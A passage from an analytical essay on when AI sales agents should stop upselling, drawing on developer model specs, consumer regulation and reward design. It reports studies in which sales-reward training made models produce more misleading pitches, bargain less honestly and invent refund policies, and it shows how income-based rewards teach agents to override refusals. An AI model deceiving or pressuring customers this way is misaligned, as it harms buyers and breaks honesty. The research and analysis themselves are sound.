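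In a good sales reply, on this account, the agent stays within the buyer's firm limits and recommends the option that fits best, or recommends buying nothing if none fits. The agent answers the objection the buyer raised, at a length that suits their urgency, and proposes a next step only if it can carry it out. These requirements would rule out the $1,050 laptop in the invented example, which exceeds the customer's $900 limit. They would usually rule out the $149 protection plan too, since it saves the average buyer $18 in repairs. The agent could still suggest the $15 adapter for an old monitor.

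But the list neither requires telling customers what the shop earns nor limits the number of offers. The instruction to answer objections suits a customer who asks "$149 for a warranty?", but a sales agent may also treat "No, thanks" as an objection to answer.

The comparison with shop staff also depends on customers being reasonably safe if they know the seller's role and hear nothing false. The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. The chatbots rarely made false claims, yet more than half of the warned readers still chose a promoted book. An honest seller would have to describe all the products even-handedly, which is more than we usually ask of shop staff.

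### What OpenAI's rules let a deployer do

Developers' published rules let the deployer restrict and direct the agent but not turn it against the customer, a middle position we can call bounded deference. A shop has good reasons to want this control. It knows which products customers keep returning, and it can't be expected to pay for an agent that recommends its competitors.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), the company's public rules for its models, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". OpenAI's own firm rules come first, then the instructions of the deployer (which the document calls the "developer"), then the customer's. OpenAI explains elsewhere that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale.

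Some of the document's rules and examples bear directly on sales. The table applies them to instructions a shop might give.

| What the shop tells its agent | What the 2025 rules imply |
|---|---|
| Don't bring up other stores | Follow it, and don't disparage the other stores if the customer asks |
| Mention the protection plan before checkout | Follow it |
| Favour our partners' products | Follow it, but don't mislead the customer by applying it quietly |
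| Favour our partners' products, and keep this confidential | The agent may keep quiet, but the shop may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies |
| Make three offers before cancelling anything, in a place where the law forbids this | Don't follow it, because the rule on obeying the law ranks higher |

The first row comes almost word for word from OpenAI's example of a store called Acme. The other rows apply more general rules. For instance, honesty is a default that rules out omitting important facts as well as lying, and a deployer can override it only with an explicit instruction. In the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, nobody told GPT-5.1 to hide the sponsorship, but it usually did, which seems to go against this default.

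The fourth row shows how weak the limit can be. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells the model to deny knowing that it is based on GPT-4, and the model complies. OpenAI adds that using a model to mislead people may violate its policies, and that it may act against the deployer's account. If a shop tells its agent to hide a commission, the model may comply, and the customer may have to rely on OpenAI to find out and punish the shop.

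OpenAI is stricter about its own sales. Its models may not pursue "revenue or upsell for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In OpenAI's example, a user on the free plan is considering an upgrade but mostly needs quick coding hints and help with emails, and says money is tight. A good reply compares the plans and explains that the free one may be enough, rather than opening with "You should definitely upgrade!" Because of the conflict of interest, the model should avoid steering people towards a paid plan unless upgrading "clearly aligns with the user's explicit goals and circumstances".

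That standard covers OpenAI's revenue and not Acme's. If it applied to a shop's agent, the agent could not push the $1,050 laptop on a customer who had asked for one under $900. A separate rule forbids the model to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including by selective emphasis, which describes much of what the bookshop chatbots did. But when a shop tells its agent to steer customers, the agenda is arguably the shop's, and the rule may not apply.

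OpenAI also promises not to allow any use of its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This is the closest the rules come to barring a deployer from turning the agent against the customer. The commitment is strong but too general to settle whether a lukewarm description of the cheaper laptop would violate it.

None of these rules specifies how many offers to make, or covers the case where a customer has already declined a plan that the shop wants mentioned. Taken literally, the shop's instruction to "mention the plan before checkout" takes priority over the customer's "no extras, please". But the agent is also supposed to follow the spirit of its instructions, and the shop probably wasn't thinking of customers who had already refused. A sensible agent would not mention the plan again, but the shop would do better to write this exception into the prompt.

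### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the rules for its models on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Much of a sales conversation consists of such situations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the rules.

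The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec probably changes little for a shop. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator, compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the promise about manipulation and the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, so a deployer's instruction still outranks a customer's request.

One smaller change matters more for unsolicited offers. OpenAI's 2025 rules required models to keep side effects to a minimum, and its examples of side effects included using up the user's time and money just by generating text. This was the closest the rules came to forbidding an agent from wasting a customer's time, and no deployer could override it. Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level principle, which explicit instructions can override.

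Under the new text, the model should also check with people when there is a new opportunity they might want. An agent could take this as a reason to bring up the $1,050 laptop. Whether it should depends on what "might want" means. If the customer has mentioned editing video and the cheaper laptop can't handle it, the agent has a reason based on something the customer said. If the agent knows only that the more expensive laptop is better, the same reasoning would apply to almost anything in the shop, and the rule would permit endless offers.

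Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The older free-plan example has the same weakness, because a user with little money and modest needs plainly shouldn't upgrade. A more useful example would show what OpenAI wants when the customer can afford the better product, might well like it, and has already picked another.

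### Anthropic's promise about advertising

Anthropic has made a narrower commitment. Qiu and Mei report that it promises to keep its assistant, Claude, free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers, and no product placements from other companies that the user didn't ask for. Taken literally, this rules out paid offers the user didn't request. ChatGPT may show some users advertisements below its answers. OpenAI says these are labelled and don't affect what the model writes.

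The promise covers what people see when they use Claude itself. It doesn't cover a travel site that runs its agent on Anthropic's model, and in the flight tests Claude 4.5 Opus often mentioned the sponsored flight. Because the promise refers to other companies' products, it also doesn't settle how Claude should talk about Anthropic's own paid plans. OpenAI has a detailed rule for the equivalent case.

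Claude's constitution sets out Anthropic's general rules for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action. A model that relies on character might respond more gracefully to a customer's refusal that no one anticipated, while one that relies on rules should be easier for a shop to predict. Neither approach by itself determines how many offers the agent should make.

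### Will competition punish a pushy agent?

A business whose agent irritates customers with too many offers may lose them, so perhaps nobody needs to tell the business when its agent should stop offering more. OpenAI partly relies on this idea in its 2025 rules, which give deployers "broad latitude" on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market".

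That is reasonable for restrictions, because customers notice them. If a shop's agent refuses to discuss returns, the customer knows at once that they haven't got an answer and can go elsewhere. An unnecessary upsell is harder to recognise, because the customer leaves with a product and a plausible reason for buying it.

Competition also works better when customers come back often. In the laptop example, the store earns $31.20 on the $780 laptop and $89.40 on a protection plan, so one plan earns almost as much as three more laptop sales. A customer who buys a laptop every five years would take about fifteen years to make those purchases, so the store has little to lose if they eventually realise the plan was a bad deal.

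A grocer has much more to lose. Suppose it earns $3 on a customer's weekly order, or $156 a year, and can earn another $1 a week by steering the customer towards more expensive brands. It then earns $208 a year from each customer who stays. If everyone who notices the steering leaves immediately, the grocer loses money once more than a quarter of customers notice. The table applies the share of people who noticed bias in the bookshop experiment to this invented grocer.

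| Agent | Share who notice and leave | Yearly profit per original customer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | $156 |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | $178 |
| Open persuasion | 22.3% | $162 |
| Persuasion with a warning and label | 39.9% | $125 |

Steering customers is profitable for the grocer unless it has to label the steering. Many people who notice bias would keep shopping there, which makes steering more profitable than the table shows. On the other hand, a weekly customer has 52 chances a year to notice, while the readers had only one, which makes it less profitable. Experience doesn't always help customers much, though. At StubHub, showing fees late in the purchase still raised spending among people who had visited the site at least ten times.

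A journalist or researcher can test an agent hundreds of times and publish the results, and one bad story may reach more people than would ever have noticed the problem themselves. But a rival can't easily profit from warning customers, for the reason Gabaix and Laibson gave about hotel extras. A customer who has learned to refuse the plan can still buy the cheap laptop from the same shop.

The market view is most convincing for general assistants, because people use them often, can switch fairly easily, and can choose between companies with different policies. Anthropic promises no advertising, and Qiu and Mei report that OpenAI keeps ads out of its paid plans, while the search assistant Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear among its related products. Qiu and Mei also think that companies able to measure commercial influence on their models' answers will be better able to keep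 users' trust. Reputation is a weak substitute for rules when people are buying things they rarely buy, such as laptops or insurance.

### Does an agent that stops decide for the customer?

An agent that withholds options also makes a choice on the customer's behalf. If it never mentions the $1,050 laptop, the customer can't decide that the keyboard is worth $270. Defenders of upselling can fairly call this paternalism, because the agent has judged that the customer is better off not knowing. They can add that people who know the market well will find the better laptop anyway, so the agent's silence mainly affects people who don't know the market.

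The new OpenAI text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how people might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

This warning applies to persistent sellers as much as to silent ones. An agent that keeps recommending the more expensive laptop because it expects the customer to be grateful later is also acting on a private guess. This is harder to justify than silence because the agent is overriding a choice the customer has stated. When a customer asks to buy the $780 laptop, the least paternalistic response is to go to checkout, unless the agent knows something that would probably change the customer's mind.

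The objection is much stronger when the agent does know such a thing. If the laptop can't run a program the customer mentioned and the agent says nothing, the customer will find out at home. The objection is also strong when a shop uses choice overload as an excuse. A manager might limit the agent to three laptops "to keep things simple" and then choose the three with the highest margins. That short list doesn't help the customer, and in the earlier search example, hiding the best options did far more harm than stopping a little too late.

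An agent can avoid most of the problem if it stops making offers but still answers fully when the customer asks what else there is, including with products that earn the shop less. This doesn't help customers who don't know what to ask. For them, the agent may only need to add one short sentence, such as "These are the three best matches out of 40 laptops under $900", to show that there are others without trying to sell any.

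Some withholding is unavoidable, because a shop with thousands of products can't show them all. To meet the objection, the agent must select for the customer's reasons and let the customer see more when they want to.

### Three agents and the same laptop

Much of the disagreement comes from treating different agents as if they had the same job. A customer who has settled on the $780 laptop could be talking to a general assistant, the shop's agent, or an agent they have asked to buy it for them.

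| | General assistant | Shop's agent | Agent buying for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer can reasonably expect | Impartial advice | Honest selling from the shop's own stock | Undivided loyalty |
| Another shop has the same laptop for $740 | Should mention it if it knows | Needn't mention it | Should buy it there, if the terms are as good |
| The $1,050 laptop is better | Mention it only if it matters for something the customer said | The same, and make clear if the shop has a special interest in selling it | Ask first, and only if the improvement is substantial |
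| The deployer earns a commission | Must not affect the advice | May affect what the shop stocks, but not how the agent describes it | Must not affect the purchase |

The shop's agent has the most freedom because customers know, or should know, that it belongs to a shop. It can offer the shop's range of products and occasionally make a relevant suggestion, but it shouldn't argue customers out of a choice for reasons it can't explain to them. This position keeps the honest seller's case for offering but requires more openness about the shop's interest than OpenAI's 2025 rules guarantee.

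For an agent that buys, the 2025 rules come close to the law of agency. The agent and the user should agree in advance on what the agent may do and spend, and the agent must not exceed those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider task would substantially improve the result, the agent should ask. It should also avoid needless questions, partly because people who must approve every trivial step may start approving everything. An agent told to buy the $780 laptop could reasonably interrupt to report the wrong keyboard layout, but not a slightly better screen.

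Some agents switch from selling for a shop to buying for the customer within one conversation. Amazon's assistant can compare two kettles on Amazon's site, which is a shop's work, and then agree to buy one for the customer when the price falls. Once the customer has handed over the purchase, they are no longer watching for a sales pitch, and they have a good claim to the agent's loyalty for that part of the task. The same applies when any shop's agent fills a cart from "coffee, pasta and something for the cat", because the customer has trusted it to choose for them, even though it may work for the shop.

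## What rule could tell an agent when to stop?

If a shop's agent may make an occasional relevant suggestion, someone has to define "occasional" and "relevant". A deployer could write a rule into the system prompt, or a developer could train a model to follow one. Possible rules range from a limit on the number of offers to a test of why the agent is making them. Some have precedents in linguistics, insurance law and financial regulation.

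### A fixed cap

The simplest rule is a cap, such as three laptops and one add-on per conversation. The agent only has to count, and anyone with the transcript can check the count. Three is a defensible number of products to compare. Li and colleagues built simulated shoppers that follow a theory of how people decide. When these shoppers face more than three options, they first discard any that fail a firm requirement, and they weigh every feature only once three or fewer remain. Li and colleagues don't claim that everyone shops this way, and someone choosing a dress by its looks may not.

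A fixed cap, such as three laptops and one add-on, fails because customers differ. Someone who has rejected three laptops as too heavy needs to see a fourth, while someone who likes the first may not need a second. The agent can also treat the cap as a target and offer every customer an add-on because the rule allows one. A deployer can game the cap by filling the three places with its most profitable laptops, or by selling a plan, a case and a mouse as a "starter bundle" that counts as one add-on.

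Caps are more useful as a backstop. Saracay and colleagues limited the agents in their tests to 20 questions and ten products per conversation, drawing on earlier estimates of how many questions people will answer before they give up.

### Asking before offering more

A rule could instead require the agent to ask a question before each offer and make the offer only if the answer supports it. The agent would then need to know which answers would change its recommendation. The shopping agent that Jarboui and Memari describe can also show a few representative products at this stage, which may help customers who can't yet say what they want.

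Saracay and colleagues argue that a helpful agent should mention features the customer has never heard of, without being asked, before the customer buys the wrong thing. But an agent can also ask too many questions. In one of their tests, a simulated customer wanted a popular ensemble film from the 1970s or 80s with a strong adult female lead. By its tenth question, GPT-5.2 was still asking how strict these preferences were instead of looking for a film.

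A deployer can game this rule with questions that almost everyone answers yes to, such as "Would you like to avoid expensive repairs?" The agent then treats the yes as a need.

European insurance sellers already work under a rule of this kind, the demands-and-needs test. According to EIOPA's *Advice, and standards for sales where no advice is given*, a page of the EU insurance authority's rulebook, even a seller who gives no advice must specify the customer's demands and needs, using information from the customer, and propose only contracts consistent with them. A seller who gives advice must also explain why a particular product would best meet the customer's needs. Shops that sell cheap cover for their own goods are often exempt, but the insurer must still arrange for someone to consider the customer's needs before proposing a policy.

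The test has a mixed record. In EIOPA's *Report on the application of the Insurance Distribution Directive (IDD)* (2022), national regulators said that selling had improved in most member states. They also said that in some, sellers treated the test as a formality or skipped it, and nudged customers into ticking a box to confirm that the contract met their needs, especially online. Some trade associations consider the test redundant for standardised products. Consumer groups want it to stay mandatory for sales without advice because of past mis-selling, according to EIOPA's *Annexes I VIII to the report on the application of the IDD* (2022).

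EIOPA (2025) also sent trained shoppers to insurers, banks, brokers and post offices in eight countries to ask about investment products that include insurance. Sellers gave complete information about costs in fewer than half of the meetings. Of the products they offered, 84% matched at least one of the shopper's needs or objectives, which is a low standard. Longer, more detailed sessions didn't produce better matches, so an agent that asks more questions may do no better for the customer.

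These were complicated products that people mostly bought face to face. Ghetu (2026) reports in *EIOPA announces a new mystery shopping exercise* that a second exercise will cover online sales of non-life insurance. Its results should be more informative about agents. Sellers increasingly use chatbots, but EIOPA (2026) notes that the directive gives no detailed guidance on advice from AI.

An agent could follow the test perfectly and still sell bad products. The $149 protection plan, for example, fits a customer's wish to avoid repair bills but saves the average buyer only $18.

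### One relevant offer, then silence

Under another rule, the agent may offer one relevant thing the customer didn't ask for, but no more unless the customer invites further offers. This resembles what people expect of each other in conversation. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed two maxims of quantity, which together tell speakers to give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

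Grice had doubts about the second maxim, because saying too much might only waste time and a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already cover the cases that matter. The same uncertainty appears in the flight tests by Wu and colleagues, who classify an unrequested sponsored flight as a breach of relevance when they set out their norms, but as a breach of quantity when they measure it.

Grice also gave a reason to keep the second maxim, which is that listeners may assume extra information has a point. A customer who picks the $780 laptop and then hears about the $1,050 one may be misled into thinking the cheaper machine isn't good enough for writing, even though the agent said nothing false.

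The first maxim is just as important for a sales agent. Wu and colleagues conclude from it that an agent must state a product's price and any sponsorship. Timing matters too. In Grice's example, someone mixing a cake doesn't want an oven cloth yet, but may want one later.

Grice's maxims describe how cooperative speakers behave, so nobody has measured their effects as regulators have measured those of insurance rules. Grice also assumed that speakers share some immediate aim. A shop and its customer both want to complete a laptop purchase, but perhaps only the shop wants to add a plan.

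To follow the one-offer rule, an agent has to judge what is relevant and remember what the customer has turned down. Yang and colleagues built an agent that handles the second task with software that blocks recommendations tied to rejected options. When they removed this block, along with checks for needless searches and unsupported product claims, the share of successful sessions fell from 82% to 68%. They didn't measure the effect of the block alone.

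The rule fails if the agent uses its one offer on the wrong thing. An agent that has mentioned the plan can't then mention a missing adapter. A deployer can also have the agent prompt the customer for an invitation, for example by asking, "Want to hear how other writers protect their laptops?" A customer who politely says "sure" has then allowed any number of offers.

### Weighing the gain against the time

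A more flexible rule, based on the search model, is for the agent to make another offer only if the customer's expected gain exceeds the cost of their time. But offers pass this test very easily if time is the only cost counted. Suppose an offer takes 20 seconds to read and the customer values their time at $18 an hour. Reading the offer costs them 10 cents. If it has a 1% chance of saving them $15, their expected gain is 15 cents, so the offer passes. Much of what a shop sells could pass too.

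The rule has to include the cost of buying something by mistake. As an invented example, suppose the agent mentions the protection plan to 100 customers:

| What happens | Customers | Effect on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They buy the plan, and it is worth $40 more to them than its price | 2 | +$40 | +$80 |
| They buy the plan and lose by it | 20 | −$131 | −$2,620 |
| They spend time reading the offer | 100 | −$0.10 | −$10 |
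| All customers together | 100 | −$25.50 on average | −$2,550 |

These customers lose 262 times as much from mistaken purchases as from the time they spend reading. An agent that counted only reading time would rate the offer as worth making.

This rule comes closest to what we care about, but the agent can't observe most of the numbers it needs. It has to guess how likely the customer is to need the product and how likely they are to buy it without needing it. A deployer can exploit this by supplying the estimates itself, for instance by counting every accepted offer as a gain to the customer.

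### A neutrality test

Under a neutrality test, the agent extends the earlier check on cart items to every offer, asking whether it would do the same if the deployer earned nothing extra. The agent doesn't have to estimate the value of the customer's time, but it does have to recognise the deployer's interest, which it may not see directly. In the laptop example, it doesn't know that the store earns 60% on the plan, but it can see the instruction to mention it and consider whether anything about this customer would have led it to mention the plan anyway.

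A model may be wrong about what it would have done. American financial rules allow for this in people by defining a conflict of interest as an interest that might incline a broker "consciously or unconsciously" towards a recommendation that isn't disinterested, as quoted in FindLaw's *Regulation Best Interest*. A disinterested agent can also make too many offers, because the test restricts its reasons for making them but not their number.

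A deployer can evade the test by building its own financial interest into the data the agent uses. If the product database contains a "recommended" score based on the store's profit margins, the agent can promote the highest-scoring products without knowing that it is favoring the store.

The nearest legal precedent is Regulation Best Interest, a rule from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). As the law firm Paul Hastings explains, brokers who recommend an investment to a retail customer must act in that customer's best interest, without putting their own interest first. The SEC chose not to define "best interest". *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations*, by the SEC's staff, says that the adviser should consider reasonably available alternatives and have a reasonable basis for the recommendation.

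The regulation replaced a weaker suitability standard for these recommendations. According to SIFMA's *Regulation Best Interest*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, brokers now explicitly have to consider cost. They must also have reason to believe that a series of recommendations, taken together, serves the customer. A shop's agent needs a similar check, because seven add-ons can each look reasonable but add up to an unreasonable purchase.

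The best evidence on such duties comes from a related rule that the US Department of Labor proposed in April 2015. It would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, a duty to put the client first, when they advised on retirement accounts. Egan, Ge and Tang (2020) found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* that sales of variable annuities, which are retirement investments that insurers sell through brokers, had been about four times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. After the proposal, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion a quarter, according to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*.

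Insurers also made cheaper annuities relatively more available, and Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall. That estimate depends on their economic model, and other changes during the year may have affected sales. Still, the market changed before the rule took effect, and a court struck the rule down in 2018. If a similar duty covered sales agents, shops might change which products they give the agent to offer, as well as what the agent says about them.

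### When to reopen a settled choice

A ban on all suggestions after the customer has chosen would spare people a lot of sales talk, but it would also stop the agent from speaking up when it can see that the purchase will go wrong. Customers often mention the decisive fact late, because choosing a laptop makes them start thinking about how they will use it.

A reasonable proposal is to let the agent reopen a choice on four grounds:

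| Ground | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Incompatibility | The laptop can't connect to the customer's monitor | Say so, and name the cheapest fix |
| Safety defect | The manufacturer has recalled the battery | Explain, and refuse to sell it |
| Cheaper equivalent | The store has the same laptop in grey for $720 | Give the price and the difference in colour |
| Unmet need | The customer said they edit video, and the laptop is too slow for it | Say so, and offer to show one that can do it |

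The grey laptop would cost the store only $2.40, because the store earns 4% of the price. But an agent that looks only for profitable suggestions would never mention it. The neutrality test should therefore also apply to what the agent leaves out, so that it doesn't withhold a fact because sharing it would reduce the store's income.

An "equivalent" option must be the same in everything the customer cares about, or the agent could pitch anything roughly similar. The sponsored flights in Wu and colleagues' tests cost far more for a similar schedule and met none of the four grounds.

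Unmet need is the easiest ground to abuse, because a deployer could decide that anyone who writes must need a better keyboard. The agent should be able to point to the customer's own words, such as "I edit video at weekends". It should also give its reason straight away, raise the matter once and keep the original choice in place unless the customer changes it. The exception is the laptop with the safety defect, which the customer shouldn't get at all.

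### The laptop example, turn by turn

The customer has seen the three laptops and says, "I'll take the $780 one." The store would like to sell them the $1,050 model, but it exceeds their $900 limit, and nothing they have said suggests the cheaper one is inadequate. The agent should reply, "That's $780 in total. Shall I take you to checkout?" If the agent needed to know whether they would use the laptop for anything besides writing, it should have asked before showing the three.

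The system prompt also includes an instruction to mention the protection plan before checkout. A cap of one add-on allows this, as does the one-offer rule, since a repair plan is relevant to a laptop. But the plan fails the neutrality test, and with the invented numbers above, it does customers more harm than good. If the store insists, the agent can at least mention the plan with its price and the odds of needing a repair.

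When the customer replies, "No thanks, no extras," the agent should drop the plan. Refusals need their own rule because not every other rule would require this. A cap of two add-ons would allow another attempt, and an agent that sincerely believed in the plan could pitch it a second time and still pass the neutrality test.

At checkout the customer adds, "Great, I can plug it into my old monitor tonight." The laptop has only USB-C ports, and the monitor is too old to have any. An agent that had used up its one offer or took "no extras" literally would have to keep quiet. But the customer was refusing optional products, not a warning that the laptop won't work with their monitor. The agent should say, "You'll need an adapter for an older monitor. We have one for $15, or you may already own one." If the customer says they have one, the agent drops the subject and takes the payment.

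| Rule | The $1,050 laptop | The protection plan | The plan again, after a refusal | The adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three laptops and one add-on | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ask first | Only if they have another use for it | Only if a repair bill would be a problem | Might ask why they refused | Yes, after asking about the monitor's sockets |
| One relevant offer, then silence | No | Yes | No | No |
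| Gain must exceed all costs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Neutrality test | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The rules agree most about the expensive laptop, because the customer gave a clear limit. They disagree about the plan and the adapter. The two rules that only count offers get both wrong, because they allow the plan, which mainly benefits the store, and block the adapter, which the customer needs.

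### A combined rule

No single rule handles all four moments well and is also easy to follow. One proposal is to combine them:

1. Before the customer chooses, show a short list, and ask a question only if the answer could change it.
2. After they choose, go to checkout unless one of the four grounds applies.
3. Offer an add-on only if something the customer has said suggests they need it, and only if the agent would offer it without the extra income.
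4. After a refusal, don't make the offer again unless the customer asks or reveals a new fact that makes it more relevant.
5. Whenever the customer asks what else there is, answer fully, including with products that earn the store less.

A cap can serve as a backstop to these points, with warnings about safety and compatibility exempt. A store that wants every customer to hear about its plan could make an exception to the third point, but the agent should mention the plan only once and say what it costs and how likely the customer is to need it.

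The agent still has to use judgement, mainly about what the customer needs. Someone who says they "write on trains" has probably given a reason to mention battery life, but perhaps not a $60 travel case. The store gives up $89.40 each time the agent doesn't offer the plan to a customer who would have accepted it, so it has a good reason to interpret "need" generously.

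## How can an agent be trained to stop?

A store can write the combined rule into its agent's system prompt, but such instructions sometimes backfire, as they did with some models in the flight tests. A developer can also train a model to follow the rule. Most training of sales agents so far rewards selling, which tends to teach them to keep offering options.

### Why a reward for sales teaches persistence

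In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the high-scoring attempts. One common method compares several attempts at the same conversation and reinforces those that score above their average.

The table shows four invented attempts that start just after the customer in the laptop example refuses the $149 protection plan. The reward is the store's income.

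| What the agent does | What the customer does | Reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to checkout | Buys the laptop | $31.20 | −$14.55 |
| Pitches the plan again | Refuses again and buys the laptop | $31.20 | −$14.55 |
| Pitches the plan again | Gives in and buys both | $120.60 | +$74.85 |
| Pitches the plan again | Leaves without buying | $0 | −$45.75 |

The attempt that respected the refusal scored below average, so training makes that reply less likely. The three attempts with a second pitch earned $50.60 on average, so training makes pitching again more likely, even though it drove away one customer in three.

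The customer who gave in paid $149 for a plan that saves the average buyer $18, yet this attempt got the highest reward. The customer who refused twice spent extra time on the second pitch, but that didn't change the reward. Any regret comes weeks later, after the attempt has been scored. Training therefore treats a customer who was glad to hear the offer the same as one who gave in to end the conversation, so the agent can learn to ignore refusals without being told to.

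Rewarding basket size has the same effect, because each extra item raises the score whether or not the customer needs it. Rewarding conversation length is worse, because each refusal also raises the score.

### What happened when researchers trained models to sell

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training models to win sales also makes them less honest. The study used two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products from Amazon, the model wrote two pitches based on the product description. GPT-4o mini played twenty customers with different life stories, who each chose the pitch they preferred. One version of the training used the winning pitches, and the other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments. The study then tested the models on another 1,024 products and used GPT-4o to check the pitches for misrepresentation.

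| Model and training | Share of customers won from the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but they come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and its figures for the untrained Llama model ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase could be noise. Qwen's misleading pitches increased more, but its sales barely improved.

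El and Zou found stronger evidence with a second set of simulated customers, described by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation again rose in all four cases, including from 2.44% to 3.58% for Llama trained on pitches and comments. People also chose the trained Llama model's pitches over the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the sales gain wasn't limited to simulated customers.

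A reward for sales can encourage false claims. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After one version of the training, the pitch included "high-quality materials", and after the other, "soft and flexible silicone", though the product description didn't mention silicone. The models had instructions to be truthful, but the reward depended only on what customers preferred.

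There seems to be no independent replication, and two related experiments had different results. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over everyday goods, rewarding it for its own profit. Training the seller lowered its honesty, as rated by another model, by up to 0.72 points on a 0-to-4 scale. With one training method, the average price rose above the most the buyer was supposed to pay. When one model learned to be both buyer and seller, its messages stayed bland and friendly while its price offers became more aggressive, so a developer who checked only the wording could miss the change.

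*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in lying after a service agent was trained on conversations that ended as its company wanted. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, tests agents on cases where a company would rather not give customers what it owes them, such as a refund. The researchers counted only cases in which the model had shown that it knew what the company owed. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 51% of these conversations before training and 52% after, and the data are compatible with anything from an 8-point fall to a 9-point rise. Only 10% of the untrained model's conversations had ended as the company wanted, so it had few examples to learn from.

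None of these experiments tested whether training for sales makes an agent continue after a refusal. El and Zou's models, for instance, wrote only one message to each customer.

### A reward that counts the customer's side

A developer could add the customer's gain to the reward and subtract the cost of their time and of repeated offers:

R = wM + G − cT − rN

M is the store's income, and w is the weight given to that income. G is what the customer gains from their purchases after paying for them. T is the number of minutes the customer spends, and c is what a minute is worth to them. N is how many times the agent repeats an offer the customer has refused, and r is the penalty for each repetition. In this invented example, w is 0.1, c is $0.30 and r is $5.

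Two dialogues start after the customer has chosen the $780 laptop and refused the plan. In the first, the agent goes to checkout. The customer mentions an old monitor, and the agent suggests a $15 adapter, which is worth $25 to the customer and earns the store $10.50. This takes a minute. In the second, the agent pitches the plan twice more over three minutes, and the customer gives in. The table omits the customer's gain from the laptop because it is the same in both.

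| | Agent stops, then mentions the adapter | Agent pitches the plan twice more |
|---|---|---|
| Store's income (M) | $41.70 | $120.60 |
| Weighted income (wM) | +4.17 | +12.06 |
| Customer's gain (G) | +10.00 | −131.00 |
| Customer's time (cT) | −0.30 | −0.90 |
| Repeated offers (rN) | 0 | −10.00 |
| Reward (R) | 13.87 | −129.84 |

A reward based on income alone would favour the second dialogue by a wide margin. If the customer had refused both extra pitches and bought only the laptop, the second dialogue would still have scored −7.78, compared with 2.82 for a one-minute checkout without the adapter. The agent would therefore learn to stop even from conversations in which its extra pitches did not affect the sale.

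If the weight on income, w, is 0.1, an add-on that earns the store $60 but leaves the customer $5 worse off adds $1 to the reward, so the agent could learn to sell it. Setting w to zero would prevent this and satisfy the neutrality test, but a store may not want to pay for training that ignores its income.

The customer's gain is the hardest term to measure. In a simulation, the developer can decide what each product is worth to each customer and hide this from the agent. With real customers, someone has to estimate this value, and a store may overestimate it. No one seems to have published a test of a reward with all four terms, but researchers have tested related ideas.

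### Rewarding what the customer is owed or how the purchase turns out

KnownLieBench also trained Llama on conversations in which customers got what the company owed them. It selected these conversations by checking what the agent had done in the company's software, so the agent couldn't earn a better score by sounding honest. Lying fell from 51% to 40%, a reduction of 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 18). In one case, a customer had received a charging station without the power adapter it needed. Before training, the agent invented a store-credit policy to avoid refunding the customer's card, but after training it made the refund.

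Another approach changes when people judge the agent. Chatbots often learn from ratings given right after a conversation, when a customer may still be pleased with a purchase they will later regret. *RLHS* (2025) describes training a chatbot on feedback that accounts for simulated later outcomes. In a study of an online marketplace, people gave a chatbot trained on immediate ratings an average of 3.74, slightly more than the *RLHS* version. Its ratings fell significantly once people learned the outcome, while those of the *RLHS* version did not fall significantly and averaged 3.71 afterward.

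### A simulated customer who loses patience

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, trained agents to phone people who had enquired about a car. The agent's aim was to get permission to add the person on WeChat, the messaging app that Chinese sellers use for follow-up. In the final test, GPT-5.5 played the customers. Each had scores between 0 and 1 for willingness to continue, trust and patience, which changed after every turn according to a table of 18 behaviours. These are the ones most relevant to stopping:

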